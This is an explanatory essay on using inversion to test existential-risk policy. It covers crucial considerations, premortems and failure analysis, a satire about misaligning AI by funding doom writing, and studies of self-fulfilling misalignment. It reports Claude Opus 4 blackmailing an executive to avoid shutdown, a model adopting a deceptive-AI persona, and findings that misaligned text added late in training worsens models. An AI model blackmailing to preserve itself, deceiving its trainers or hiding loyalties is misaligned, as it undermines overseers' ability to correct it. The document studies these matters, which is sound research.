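# Asking how one would raise or lower existential risk on purpose, as a test of AI policy

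## What the question asks and why the answer is not obvious

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Governments, charities, companies and academics try to reduce it through work on artificial intelligence, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. One way to test their plans is to ask what you would do if you wanted to increase existential risk, and whether any of it resembles what people already do to reduce it.

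Part of the answer is easy. Someone trying to raise existential risk might try to start a war between nuclear powers or publish instructions for making a dangerous virus, and no safety plan looks like that. But the same person might also want powerful AI to arrive early, from several rival companies founded by able people, and the record of AI safety work bears an uncomfortable resemblance to that plan. Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, points out that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Schmied tentatively puts the chance that the field has been net positive at about 60%, which is low for a field whose purpose is to reduce the risk.

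### The terms

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines it as a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. The word "premature", which was absent from his earlier definition in *Existential Risks*, excludes an extinction that comes as late as physics allows. The philosopher Hilary Greaves remarks in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the heat death of the universe will eventually end humanity, and an extinction that late is not a catastrophe in any sense that bears on a decision.

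Bostrom distinguishes four classes of existential risk, and extinction is only one of them. Humanity could also survive without ever reaching technological maturity, which is roughly the most that technology could do for it. It could reach maturity in a way that is badly and irreparably flawed, or reach it well and then ruin its prospects. All four outcomes are permanent, which excludes most of what people call catastrophes. Bostrom notes that the world wars and the Spanish flu scarcely show on a graph of world population. So an action can prevent many deaths and still leave existential risk unchanged, or even raise it.

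An intervention is an action someone takes to change a risk, such as a law, a research programme, a grant or a delay. Its sign is whether it raises or lowers the risk once all its effects are counted. Inversion means asking how to cause an outcome in order to find ways to prevent it. The investor Charlie Munger liked to quote the mathematician Carl Jacobi's advice to "invert, always invert", according to Rise With Drew's *Charlie Munger on how to be miserable*. In a graduation speech, Munger (1986) explained how to guarantee a miserable life and left the students to do the opposite.

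An intervention that raises risk when it was meant to lower it can do as much harm as a success would have done good. Effective altruists, who look for ways to do the most good with limited resources, commonly believe that the best interventions do orders of magnitude more good than the average one. In *Counterproductive Altruism*, Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the reasons for this belief apply equally to harm, so the worst well-meant interventions do very large amounts of it. They argue, for example, that someone who takes up an important project may crowd out a more competent person, and that if the project then fails, the loss is as large as the gain from success would have been.

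### Three uses of the question

People put the inverted question to different purposes, and an answer that serves one of them may be useless for another.

The most familiar purpose of the question is to find ways a plan can fail, and nobody has to want the failure to ask it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) stress that an AI catastrophe does not require a hostile AI. They look for the barriers that would have to fail: technical alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals and values its developers intend), evaluation, containment, governance, intervention once trouble has started, and recovery. The failure of each barrier needs its own evidence, since proof that AI can cause severe disruption does not show that it could kill everyone. The exercise yields a list of weak points to strengthen, but it assumes that the plan is worth having.

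One way to check a plan is to imagine an adversary who wants the outcome it is meant to prevent, and ask whether that person would fight the plan, ignore it or pay for it. The fictional organisation Effective Evil, which tries to end humanity by funding AI safety advocates, is a joke based on this check. Doing the check honestly is harder than it sounds. McChrystal Group's *Asking what if and five other lessons in red teaming* describes a mistake that intelligence analysts call mirroring, which means judging a threat from one's own point of view instead of the adversary's. The answer also depends on what would happen without the plan. Someone who opposes safety laws will fight a weak one if the alternative is no law, but may lobby for the same text if the alternative is a strong law.

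The inverted question can also help to find which effect determines whether an intervention raises or lowers risk overall. Most interventions worth arguing about have effects in both directions, and someone who wanted more risk would care about only some of them. The effect that person would try to enlarge is the one to measure. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives an example. Advances in an AI system's general ability often improve particular safety scores too, so a better score is evidence of lower overall risk only if safety has improved relative to ability. Someone who wanted more risk would welcome the extra ability and would not mind the better score.

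### The traveller with the broken compass

An effect that determines whether a policy raises or lowers existential risk can be what Bostrom (2014) calls a crucial consideration. His Oxford talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, describes a traveller crossing a forest with a map and a compass. The traveller makes small corrections to the heading, and works out how much drinking water to pour away to walk faster without running out. Then the traveller looks more closely at the compass and finds that the magnet has come loose. The needle could be pointing anywhere, so the earlier corrections are worthless.

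A crucial consideration would overturn a conclusion about where to direct effort, rather than just adjust it as an ordinary consideration would. One such discovery would be tolerable, but they can come in a series, each reversing the last. Bostrom calls such a series a deliberation ladder.

His main example is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. The potential benefits to medicine and clean energy favour funding, but the technology might also yield new weapons of mass destruction, which counts against it. If nanotechnology is possible, though, somebody will eventually develop it, and it would be better for responsible people to do so first, which favours funding. But they are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare, which counts against it. Yet nobody prepares seriously until a massive project is under way, and a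 project that starts early, with less knowledge to build on, takes longer to finish and so leaves more time to prepare. That favours going as fast as possible. However, superintelligent AI might remove the danger from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not reduce the danger from AI, so it would be better for AI to come first, and one should oppose the funding. But opposition would antagonise the scientists whose help one needs for smaller, more achievable safeguards, so perhaps one should say nothing.

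Bostrom stops after seven steps but sees no reason to think that the series ends there. Some steps are weaker than others. The case for going as fast as possible, which he takes from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, fails if anybody can persuade people to prepare before the big project begins. Whether anybody can is a guess about how institutions behave, and it determines whether a large research budget helps or harms.

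Bostrom suggests settling whether more of a few broad quantities would be good or bad before arguing about particular projects. He wants quantities for which we can answer that with some confidence and easily tell whether a given action raises or lowers them. In 2014 he wanted faster progress on controlling AI and more international peace, and slower progress in computer hardware, nanotechnology and AI itself. His slides put question marks next to economic growth and the prevention of small and medium-sized catastrophes. On this view, even trivial improvements become doubtful. A secretary who sets up a mailing list for Oxford's computer science department saves everyone a little time, but the main effect on the world may be that AI arrives slightly sooner, and Bostrom thinks the secretary may well have made things worse in expectation. He also cautions against hasty, irreversible steps, and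 advises changing one's estimates by less than a new argument seems to warrant, since another argument may follow.

### A safety measure that raises the risk

Some invented numbers show how a sign can flip without anybody making a mistake. Suppose that some company or government will build a dangerous system with probability 0.5, and that the system, once it exists, will cause an existential catastrophe with probability 0.10. If there is no other danger, the existential risk is

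0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, or 5%.

Researchers now find a safety measure, and it works. The chance of catastrophe, given the system, falls from 0.10 to 0.08. But a safer system is a more attractive thing to build, and the chance that somebody builds it rises to 0.7. The risk is now

0.7 × 0.08 = 0.056, or 5.6%.

The measure does everything its designers promised, but it increases the overall risk. At the old 0.5 chance of building, the safety gain lowers the risk by 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, or 1 percentage point. The added 0.2 chance of building raises it by 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.016, or 1.6 points.

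If *p* is the new chance of building, the measure lowers the risk only if *p* × 0.08 is less than 0.05, which means that *p* must be below 0.625. Cutting the danger by a fifth therefore lowers the risk only if the chance of building rises by less than a quarter, and in the example it rose by two fifths. A measure that halved the danger could never raise the risk in this way, because the chance of building would have to more than double from 0.5, and probabilities stop at 1. The original measure couldn't raise the risk either if the system had already been at least 80% likely to be built, because even certainty of building would then give a risk of 8%, no higher than before. The worry is therefore strongest when the builders are undecided, and very weak when the system would be built anyway.

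| Chance of catastrophe, given the system | Chance of building 0.5 | Chance of building 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5% | 7% |
| 0.08 | 4% | 5.6% |

An adversary would prefer the 7% case, in which the builders feel reassured and the system is no safer. A measure that only looks effective produces this case. Somebody who wants less risk should aim for the 4% case, in which the safety measure is in place and a separate rule or agreement holds the chance of building at 0.5. If that chance has risen to 0.7 for unrelated reasons, such as cheaper computing, the measure lowers the risk from 7% to 5.6% and is plainly good. The measure's overall effect therefore depends on how much of the rise from 0.5 to 0.7 it causes. Without an estimate of that, withholding a working safety measure in the hope of scaring builders off would be second-guessing, which means choosing an action for the reaction it is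 expected to provoke instead of for its direct effect.

In an October 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, raised the possibility that alignment research makes people more confident that they can control their AI systems, and so more willing to press on. There are parallels outside AI. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) cites a 2004 study by Hagel and Meeuwisse, who found an association between helmet mandates in youth ice hockey and more aggressive play. It also cites Wilde's 1982 theory that people keep to a target level of risk, so they take more risks when something makes them safer.

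These parallels don't fully support the example. Even if Wilde's theory holds completely, the risk only returns to its original level, which here means a chance of building of exactly 0.625. The world ends up worse off only if the chance of building rises above that. This could happen where one body makes one large decision. A government that decides against building at a 10% chance of disaster but in favor at 8% moves the chance of building from nearly 0 to nearly 1. But a finding about hockey players is poor evidence that AI developers decide this way.

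The measure can still lower the total risk if a world without the system faces some other existential risk that the system would remove. The sums so far set that other risk at zero. If it is 3%, it adds 1.5 points to the total before the measure (half of 3%) and 0.9 points after it (three tenths of 3%), and both totals come to 6.5%. Above 3%, the measure lowers the total, even with the extra building. Bostrom makes the same argument without numbers. He would prefer slower progress in computer hardware, because faster machines bring AI sooner, but if nanotechnology were about to kill everyone, he might want to try AI as soon as possible.

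Karnofsky thinks the odds that a given piece of AI safety work does good over the very long run are "worse than 51/49", only just better than even, because so many considerations point in opposite directions. This is close to what philosophers call cluelessness about the consequences of one's actions. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thinks 60/40 is fair for alignment and security research judged only by how it will look in 20 to 50 years, and Karnofsky mostly agrees that a narrower aim allows more confidence. Wiblin also thinks almost all of this work is far more likely to turn out not to have mattered than to have helped or harmed.

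## How engineers and planners ask how to make a thing fail

Soviet engineers turned inversion into a written procedure in the 1970s. American project managers later adopted a related technique, the premortem, and psychologists have since tested it on students, soldiers and engineers. Their results give some idea of whether asking how a plan could fail improves the plan.

### Sabotage on paper

The Soviet procedure belongs to TRIZ, the Russian acronym for a theory of inventive problem solving that Genrich Altshuller and his followers developed. In *Applying the Anticipatory Failure Determination at a Very Early Stage*, Chybowski, Gawdzińska and Souchkov (2018) trace the procedure to Voluslav Mitrofanov, a teacher of invention in Leningrad who solved research problems with what he called the opposite experiment. His student Boris Zlotin turned it into a method in 1977 and developed it further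 with Alla Zusman in 1984. They called it subversion analysis, or sabotage analysis. It got its present name, anticipatory failure determination, after it reached the United States.

The usual alternative is failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers list what each part of a system is for, ask what might happen if the part doesn't do it, and estimate how bad, how likely and how detectable that would be. Ungvari, in *The Anticipatory Failure Determination Fact Sheet*, objects that the people doing the analysis have the same habits of mind that produced the design, and that engineers dislike admitting that their designs can fail. He also points out that the method misses harm from a part that works. Applied to a handgun, it covers a gun that doesn't fire but not a working gun that a child takes to school.

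His remedy is to replace "what might go wrong?" with "how could I make it go wrong?", and he compares the engineer who does so to a defence lawyer turned prosecutor. Someone who doubts that anything will go wrong can answer the first question with "not much", but has to design a failure to answer the second.

For a failure that nobody has yet seen, engineers follow roughly this procedure. They state what the system should do and describe a run in which everything goes right. They then invert the problem by asking how to produce the failure, and write down the obvious ways. Next they list all the resources already present in the system or its surroundings that a saboteur could use: materials, energy, space, time, information and people. They look for combinations that would produce the failure, and ask how to make it worse and how to hide it. They work on blocking what they have found only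 after completing these steps.

The list of resources is useful because it keeps the engineers from inventing failures that depend on something from outside the system, such as a bomb or a burglar. If everything a disaster requires is already in the system, the disaster can happen without a saboteur.

Engineers also use the method on past faults that nobody can explain. In *A Study of Anticipatory Failure Determination (AFD) based on Scenario Analysis Methods* (2024), Yun, Song and colleagues describe the same shift from asking why a fault happens to asking how to make it happen. The investigator can then test whether the supposed cause reproduces the fault. If it doesn't, that counts against the hypothesis. Nobody can run that test on an existential catastrophe, so a proposed way to cause one remains a hypothesis.

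### Bubbles under a ship

Chybowski and colleagues tried the method on a concept-stage invention described in a patent application. The invention is supposed to reduce a ship's fuel use. Heaters in the hull, below the waterline, boil seawater and drive air out of it. The steam and air form a layer of bubbles around the hull, which reduces drag and removes anything growing on it. A control unit regulates the heaters, and a coating protects the hull.

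The researchers listed fourteen functions, meaning things that one component does to another, such as the control unit controlling the power supply or the operator maintaining the heaters. The resources they listed included electricity, heat and metal, but also the time since the last maintenance, the ship's inertia, and its noise and vibration. They then asked how each function could combine with the resources to produce a failure, and added failures from outside, such as a blackout or running aground.

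They ended up with 18. The heaters could burn out, the operator could get an electric shock, and a person or animal in the water could swim into the steam and die. Other failures could happen without anything breaking first. The bubbles could set up waves that increase friction and slow the ship down. They could also damage the hull through cavitation, the violent collapse of bubbles against a surface.

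The researchers ranked the failures by scoring each from 0 to 1 on eight criteria, including probability, harm to people and cost, and adding up the scores. Flooding of the hull came first with 6.6, and an operator who stops supervising the system came second with 5.9. But flooding scored only 0.1 for probability, while the operator failure scored 0.9. Multiplying each failure's probability by the sum of its other seven scores gives the operator failure 0.9 × 5.0 = 4.5 and flooding 0.1 × 6.5 = 0.65, which moves flooding from first place to thirteenth.

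A shipowner who can't afford to lose a ship might still rank flooding first. Asking how to cause a failure shows a way it could happen, but not how likely that is. Someone has to estimate the probability separately, and the ranking can depend on how they do it.

Chybowski and colleagues stop at the ranking, but a designer could then turn to Ungvari's list of ways to block a failure, which includes removing the source of harm, isolating the system from it, and making it easier to detect. If the heaters sit in openings in the hull, the designer could mount them against unbroken plating instead, so that a lost heater leaves no hole. To guard against an absent operator, the designer could add a switch that cuts the power when nobody responds to a prompt.

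The designer would then have to ask how to make the new design fail, because every fix gives the saboteur something else to work with. The switch might stick. It also makes leaving the controls less dangerous, so operators may leave them more often, much as a safer system may tempt more people to build it.

Ungvari rates the method's thoroughness "good to excellent", against "fair to good" for failure mode and effects analysis, but gives no data. Yun and colleagues set out to investigate its effectiveness and offer a case study. Chybowski and colleagues cite other case studies, on a car engine, a cable and a mountain expedition. Cases like these show that people can carry out the procedure, but not that it finds more failures than the conventional one. To test that, someone would have to give the same system to comparable teams using different methods and count the failures each team found.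 Researchers have done this for the premortem.

### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein observes in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that people with doubts about a project are often reluctant to voice them during planning. In a premortem, the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager. Afterwards, the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

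In *The premortem*, Collins retells one of Klein's examples, a military project to build software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, a team member who had been silent until then said the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. It turned out that the developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

Contractors at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear facility, take the pretence further. The facilitator describes an imagined failure so complete that former colleagues avoid each other's eyes in the street, according to *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), a guide from EFCOG, a group of US Department of Energy contractors. The team then writes in silence for up to 20 minutes, so that the loudest people can't steer the rest.

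A team running a premortem can consider deliberate harm, though it may overlook it because nobody has to play the saboteur. Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, in *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* (2022), ran two premortems on a scheme to lend tablets through libraries to people who had hardly used a computer. Their six-person team imagined a borrower who breaks a tablet and hides the damage, or who installs malware on it. It proposed allowing only essential software, tracking the tablets and disabling them remotely. In about an hour and a half, the team came up with 30 failures and 33 solutions, 15 of which no member had thought of before. Bettin and colleagues warn that a premortem doesn't guarantee a complete list, and that where the hazards are high it should supplement rather than replace more deliberate methods.

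### What the experiments measured

A 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might have. The paper did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so someone who would have listed ten reasons might list thirteen without the extra three being useful. Advocates of the premortem often quote the 30% figure. Klein cites the paper as showing that people get 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for an outcome when they imagine that it has already happened. Collins checked this claim against the paper and reported the discrepancy, but the Savannah River guide repeats the figure as an increase in the ability to identify risks.

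A plausible explanation for the extra reasons is that people explaining a past failure, even an imaginary one, tend to think of causes that don't occur to them when they look ahead. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) give the example of someone buying a house in 2015 who asks, "Here in 2035, why is my house worth less than what I paid?" They expect this kind of question to dampen excessive optimism, but add that it needs more research.

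Most of the later experiments measured confidence. Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu pandemic and divided them among five conditions. By Collins's account, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar fall among 53 students given a cybersecurity plan. Students who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a further experiment with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in a group made no significant difference.

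Losing confidence in a plan is an improvement only if people were overconfident. The recovery in confidence in the pandemic experiment is even harder to interpret. It is reassuring if the solutions were good, but people may also feel better about a plan just because they have written something next to each of its faults.

The best evidence on quality comes from an experiment by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), which Collins describes. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better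 changes to the plan. They were also more likely to spot the serious problems that the planners of the real project behind the scenario had missed. This is close to what one would want from such an exercise, but 101 people make only about 17 to 25 teams, and they all worked on one scenario.

A field trial with 52 army cadets came closer to measuring results. Teams of cadets completed six timed exercises that needed planning, half of them with a premortem and half with a standard military method of evaluating plans. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls, showed less fixation, and spent no more time on planning or execution. Two further experiments compared the premortem with asking people to imagine the worst case. One, with 72 people, found no significant difference in the number of reasons or solutions they gave. In the other, 82 people worked on an unfamiliar plan, and the premortem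 produced more reasons. So some of the benefit may come from simply thinking about failure, whether or not people treat it as certain.

The Savannah River contractors have the longest record. Their 39 premortems identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 each, in sessions of about three hours. Of the 425 risks that reached the projects' official registers, 313, or 74%, came from premortems. Project teams found the other 112 later, when they reviewed the projects element by element. The contractors call the technique far more efficient than the alternatives, but the premortem always came first, when the obvious risks had yet to be listed. A fair comparison would have started some projects with the review. It is more informative that specialists who had just imagined total disaster still missed about a quarter of the risks that reached the registers, and nobody knows how many the review missed.

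### Knowing how it fails and doing something about it

A list of failures is useful only if somebody acts on it. Linnea Gandhi, Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer looked at this in *Problems with Premortems* (2021), which covers three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in all. People predicted the results of basketball playoffs or fantasy football, set health goals, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then imagined doing badly and explained why. Others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine anything.

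People who imagined doing badly became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined doing well. They also put more of the blame on things they couldn't control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less on their own skill and effort. When people had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or revising a prediction, the groups did not differ in whether they took it.

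These were individuals making predictions and pursuing their own goals, so the result may not carry over to a team with a manager and a budget. But a team can fail to act too. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams (68 people) that did a premortem early in a year-long video game project. The teams found an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. One common reason was that the game was too complex, with too many levels or branching paths, but few teams made their game simpler.

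The wording of the question might matter. Someone asked "Why did it fail?" can blame bad luck, but someone asked "How could I make it fail?" has to name things a saboteur could act on, and the planner can often act on them too. That would favour the Soviet version of the exercise, but the studies by Gandhi and her colleagues did not compare the two wordings.

The length of the list may matter as well. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) proposed that people judge by how easily thoughts come to mind, not only by their content. On their account, someone who easily lists three ways to fail will think failure likely, but someone who struggles to list twelve may conclude that success is likely. They tested this on students before an exam. If they are right, a facilitator who demands an exhaustive list could leave a team more confident. The finding is shaky, though. In *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect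 and Planning Fallacy*, Munnich, Ortega and colleagues (2018) tried and failed to reproduce the part in which listing reasons they might do badly eliminated students' overconfidence.

A premortem usually starts once there is a plan, when the team has already convinced itself that the plan is good. *When deciding creates overconfidence* (Boyle, Russo and Kim, 2025) shows that people distort information while they are making a decision, and that this distortion contributes to overconfidence. It might do more good to ask how to make each rival plan fail before choosing among them.

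### The opposite of the worst plan

Even a perfect inversion wouldn't show what to do. Suppose a plan consists of ten yes-or-no choices, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible plans. Identifying the worst plan rules out only that one. Inversion achieves more when it finds a choice that would ruin any plan containing it, since that rules out half of the plans. After three such discoveries, 128 plans remain, and some of them may be very bad for reasons nobody has thought of.

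It is tempting to take the worst plan and reverse every choice in it. This does produce the best plan if the right answer to each choice is the same whatever the other answers are. But choices often interact, as they would on the ship with the bubbles. Suppose that the heaters damage a hull that has no protective coating, and that the coating costs money and does nothing unless there are heaters. With invented numbers for the value to the shipowner:

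| | No coating | Coating |
|---|---|---|
| No heaters | 0 | −1 |
| Heaters | −5 | 3 |

Of the four plans, the worst is to install heaters without a coating. The opposite plan, a coating without heaters, ranks third, below leaving the ship alone. The best plan is to install both, and a shipowner who learned from the exercise only that heaters wreck hulls would never find it.

Many choices are also matters of degree. Chybowski and colleagues' list of failures includes both too much steam and too little. Someone who wanted to wreck the system might turn the heaters up all the way, but turning them off would leave the ship with an expensive system that does nothing. Similarly, someone who wants more existential risk might want powerful AI as soon as possible, but the latest possible date isn't necessarily the safest, because AI that arrives earlier might remove other dangers. Someone can learn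 which clauses to cut from a law by drafting it as if they opposed safety, but they still need separate evidence that any of the remaining versions would work.

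## A fictional plan to end humanity by funding AI safety advocates

Effective Evil, the fictional funder of AI safety advocates, appears in two pieces of satire by the pseudonymous writer lsusr. The central step of its plan relies on a claim about how AI systems learn, which researchers have since tested on real systems.

### What the villains do

In "Effective Evil's AI Misalignment Plan", Dr Susan Connor has risen through the ranks of Effective Evil by learning to put cholera in a well and push a highway through a planning meeting. She notices that nobody there talks about AI. The official policy is to solve the alignment problem so that a superintelligent AI can do something worse to the universe than turn it into paperclips. But the organisation has no alignment scientists and instead funds outside groups that campaign to stop AI from killing everyone. Connor demands an explanation from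 her division chief, Douglas Morbus.

Morbus asks her what these groups do. She says they mostly explain, in many different ways, that a superintelligence will inevitably pursue its own values and kill everyone without warning. He asks what happens when somebody trains a superintelligent language model on those explanations. Connor goes quiet, then mouths the word "infohazard".

"Infohazard" is short for information hazard, Bostrom's term for the risk that spreading true information will do harm. The usual worry is about human readers, such as someone who finds instructions for making a virus. In the story, the danger comes from a machine trained on the advocates' warnings. The warnings needn't be true when the advocates write them, because the training makes them true.

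The earlier sketch, "Effective Evil", is written as a leaked board meeting, and its villains' plans go less well. They can't build an evil AI without solving alignment, and they complain that the alignment research they produce is "often used for good". They also hesitate to release their deadliest diseases, since governments would quickly eradicate them and learn how to stop the next one. So the villains, too, have trouble telling whether an action would raise or lower risk. Morbus never considers that his own plan might backfire in the same way.

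### What the plan needs

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. This stage is called pretraining, and a shorter stage on selected text, called midtraining, often follows it. In post-training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers and rewards the behaviour it wants. Morbus is betting on self-fulfilling misalignment, the hypothesis that AI systems behave worse because their training text describes AI behaving badly. For his plan to work, six things have to be true:

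1. The money produces warnings that nobody would have written without it, and enough of them to matter among trillions of words.
2. Developers train on these warnings, and don't filter them out or outweigh them with other text.
3. The model learns a habit from the warnings as well as a fact. A model that merely knows people expect AI to rebel is no use to Morbus.
4. The habit survives post-training, even though the developer is trying to train such habits out.
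5. The habit makes the difference. It must persist in a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and that system must not have been going to do so anyway.
6. The warnings do more harm through the machines that train on them than good through the people who read them.

The fifth condition conflicts with what Morbus's grantees believe. His plan needs them to be right that AI could kill everyone but wrong about the reason. Many of them argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, so a capable AI will seek power whether or not it has read about AI doing so. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, an essay named after a word for ideas that bring themselves about, makes this point against the whole hypothesis, arguing that a superhuman AI would need no inspiration from human stories. If that is right, the AI was already dangerous and Morbus's funding made no difference.

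The third condition has better support. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on text stating separately that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it behaved as the text described and answered in German.

Something similar happened by accident at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company had published transcripts from an experiment on an AI that deceives its trainers. During Claude 4's training, the model sometimes took on the persona of that deceptive AI, and Anthropic had to take extra measures to remove the persona. General warnings about superintelligence may be less potent than such transcripts. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by AI Futures Project,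 the group behind the AI takeover scenario *AI 2027*, mentions an expert who worries more about text that names a specific model, since a later model may identify with it. If the expert is right, Morbus is funding the wrong authors, since AI companies already publish detailed accounts of their own models' misbehaviour without its money.

### Six percentage points

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained language models from scratch and varied only what the training text said about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the leading commercial systems, and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

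One model got ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most of the text about AI, replacing about 9% of the documents. A third got the ordinary text plus invented documents in which an AI faces a choice and takes the harmful option. These made up about 1% of its text and were written as news stories, research papers, lectures and science fiction. The last model got a similar amount of documents in which the AI behaves well, often after considering the harmful option and rejecting it.

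The researchers then gave the models thousands of questions with two possible answers, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it share the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from the people checking. On the 2,671 questions drawn from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned answer 45% of the time. The rate was 51% with the bad text added, 31% with text about AI filtered out, and 9% with the good text added.

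Six points is a small gain for Morbus, and even that overstates the effect of the bad documents. A model that answered these questions at random would be misaligned 50% of the time, so 51% doesn't indicate much of a preference for misaligned answers. The researchers had also written the bad documents to match the questions, with an average of 2,780 documents for each one. They had written none for another 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook on AI safety. On those, the model chose the misaligned answer 40% of the time with or without the bad text, but the good text cut that rate to 6%.

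The researchers then put all four models through the same post-training. After that, the model trained on the bad text behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, though not as well as the one trained on the good text. The effect had reversed, so the fourth condition failed. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that was trained on a lot of it early on. They cite earlier work that found some toxic text in pretraining can make the final model safer.

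The amount of text involved also counts against the plan. An average of 2,780 documents for each of 2,671 questions is about 7.4 million documents. Those used in training came to about 5.5 billion tokens, or very roughly 4 billion words. A think tank that published a thousand words a day would need about 11,000 years to write that much. A leading commercial model trains on far more text than these small ones did, so 1% of its text would be even more. AI Futures Project calls anything its own members write "a drop in the ocean". But nobody knows whether the effect depends on the share of the text. Tice and colleagues leave open the possibility that a fixed quantity is enough, however much other text the model trains on, which would make Morbus's plan more likely to work.

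His plan is also more likely to work if the bad text comes late in training. In further runs, the researchers added it only during midtraining or in a short extra stage at the end, using less than a tenth as much of it.

| Text about AI | Misaligned answers, article questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad text throughout | 51% | 40% |
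| Bad text in midtraining only | 67% | 60% |
| Bad text at the very end | 74% | 68% |
| Good text throughout | 9% | 6% |
| Good text at the very end | 1% | 1% |

Bad text added late in training had a large effect, even on questions that none of the documents matched. Tice and colleagues report that late additions could leave a model worse even after post-training, so stories about evil AI may be harmful to train on. But the developer, not the author, decides which text comes last in training, which is a problem for Morbus. Anyone who could make that choice would already work inside the company, and Tice and colleagues note that there are simpler ways to misalign a model on purpose.

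### What Anthropic measured and what it inferred

The opposite plan is to give a model stories about AI behaving well, and Anthropic has tried it on models that people use. In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, an AI managing a fictional company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that an executive is having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then one of Anthropic's best models, resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

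*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this. Researchers there trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, and on fictional stories about AI living up to it. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many were about situations no more dramatic than a difficult conversation. In a separate experiment, models trained on constitution documents kept their lead throughout reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good behaviour.

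The researchers found a more efficient remedy than good stories. They trained a model on a small set of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice, which cut misbehaviour on three tests of this kind from 22% to 3% or less. Training on thousands of examples of an AI resisting temptation in situations much like the tests cut it only to 15%, though it fell further when the AI in the examples also explained its reasons. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test.

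Besides these measurements, Anthropic offered an explanation of where the blackmail came from. According to *'Maybe me too'* (Rogelberg, 2026) in *Fortune*, the company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The technical account is more tentative, saying only that Claude "most likely" picked up its expectations about AI from science fiction.

Kutasov and colleagues do have evidence that the behaviour came from pretraining and that post-training had failed to remove it. Reinforcement learning reduced the misbehaviour, which counts against the idea that Anthropic had been rewarding it by mistake. On one test the model also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, as if it were falling back on a more general idea of what an AI does. But this evidence doesn't show which part of the pretraining text was responsible. To find out,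 Anthropic would have had to train a Claude without the stories about evil AI and see whether it still resorted to blackmail, and the researchers report no such experiment.

*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* offers two other explanations. Claude may have learned from the many stories in which humans blackmail each other, and from the convention that a secret revealed early in a story gets used later. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. Training on many good stories could have outweighed either cause, so the fall from 65% to 19% fits all of these explanations about equally well. A commenter who defends Anthropic replies that the result at least makes its account plausible, which seems fair. Tice and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they filtered out AI text and saw a fall from 45% to 31%. But they used small models, and the filter removed much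 harmless writing about AI along with the portrayals of villains.

### How strong the opposite is

Tice and colleagues' main result suggests that the villain's plan would have a weak effect and its opposite a strong one. The bad text raised the rate of misaligned answers by 6 points, while the good text lowered it by 36. Two later studies make the good text look less impressive.

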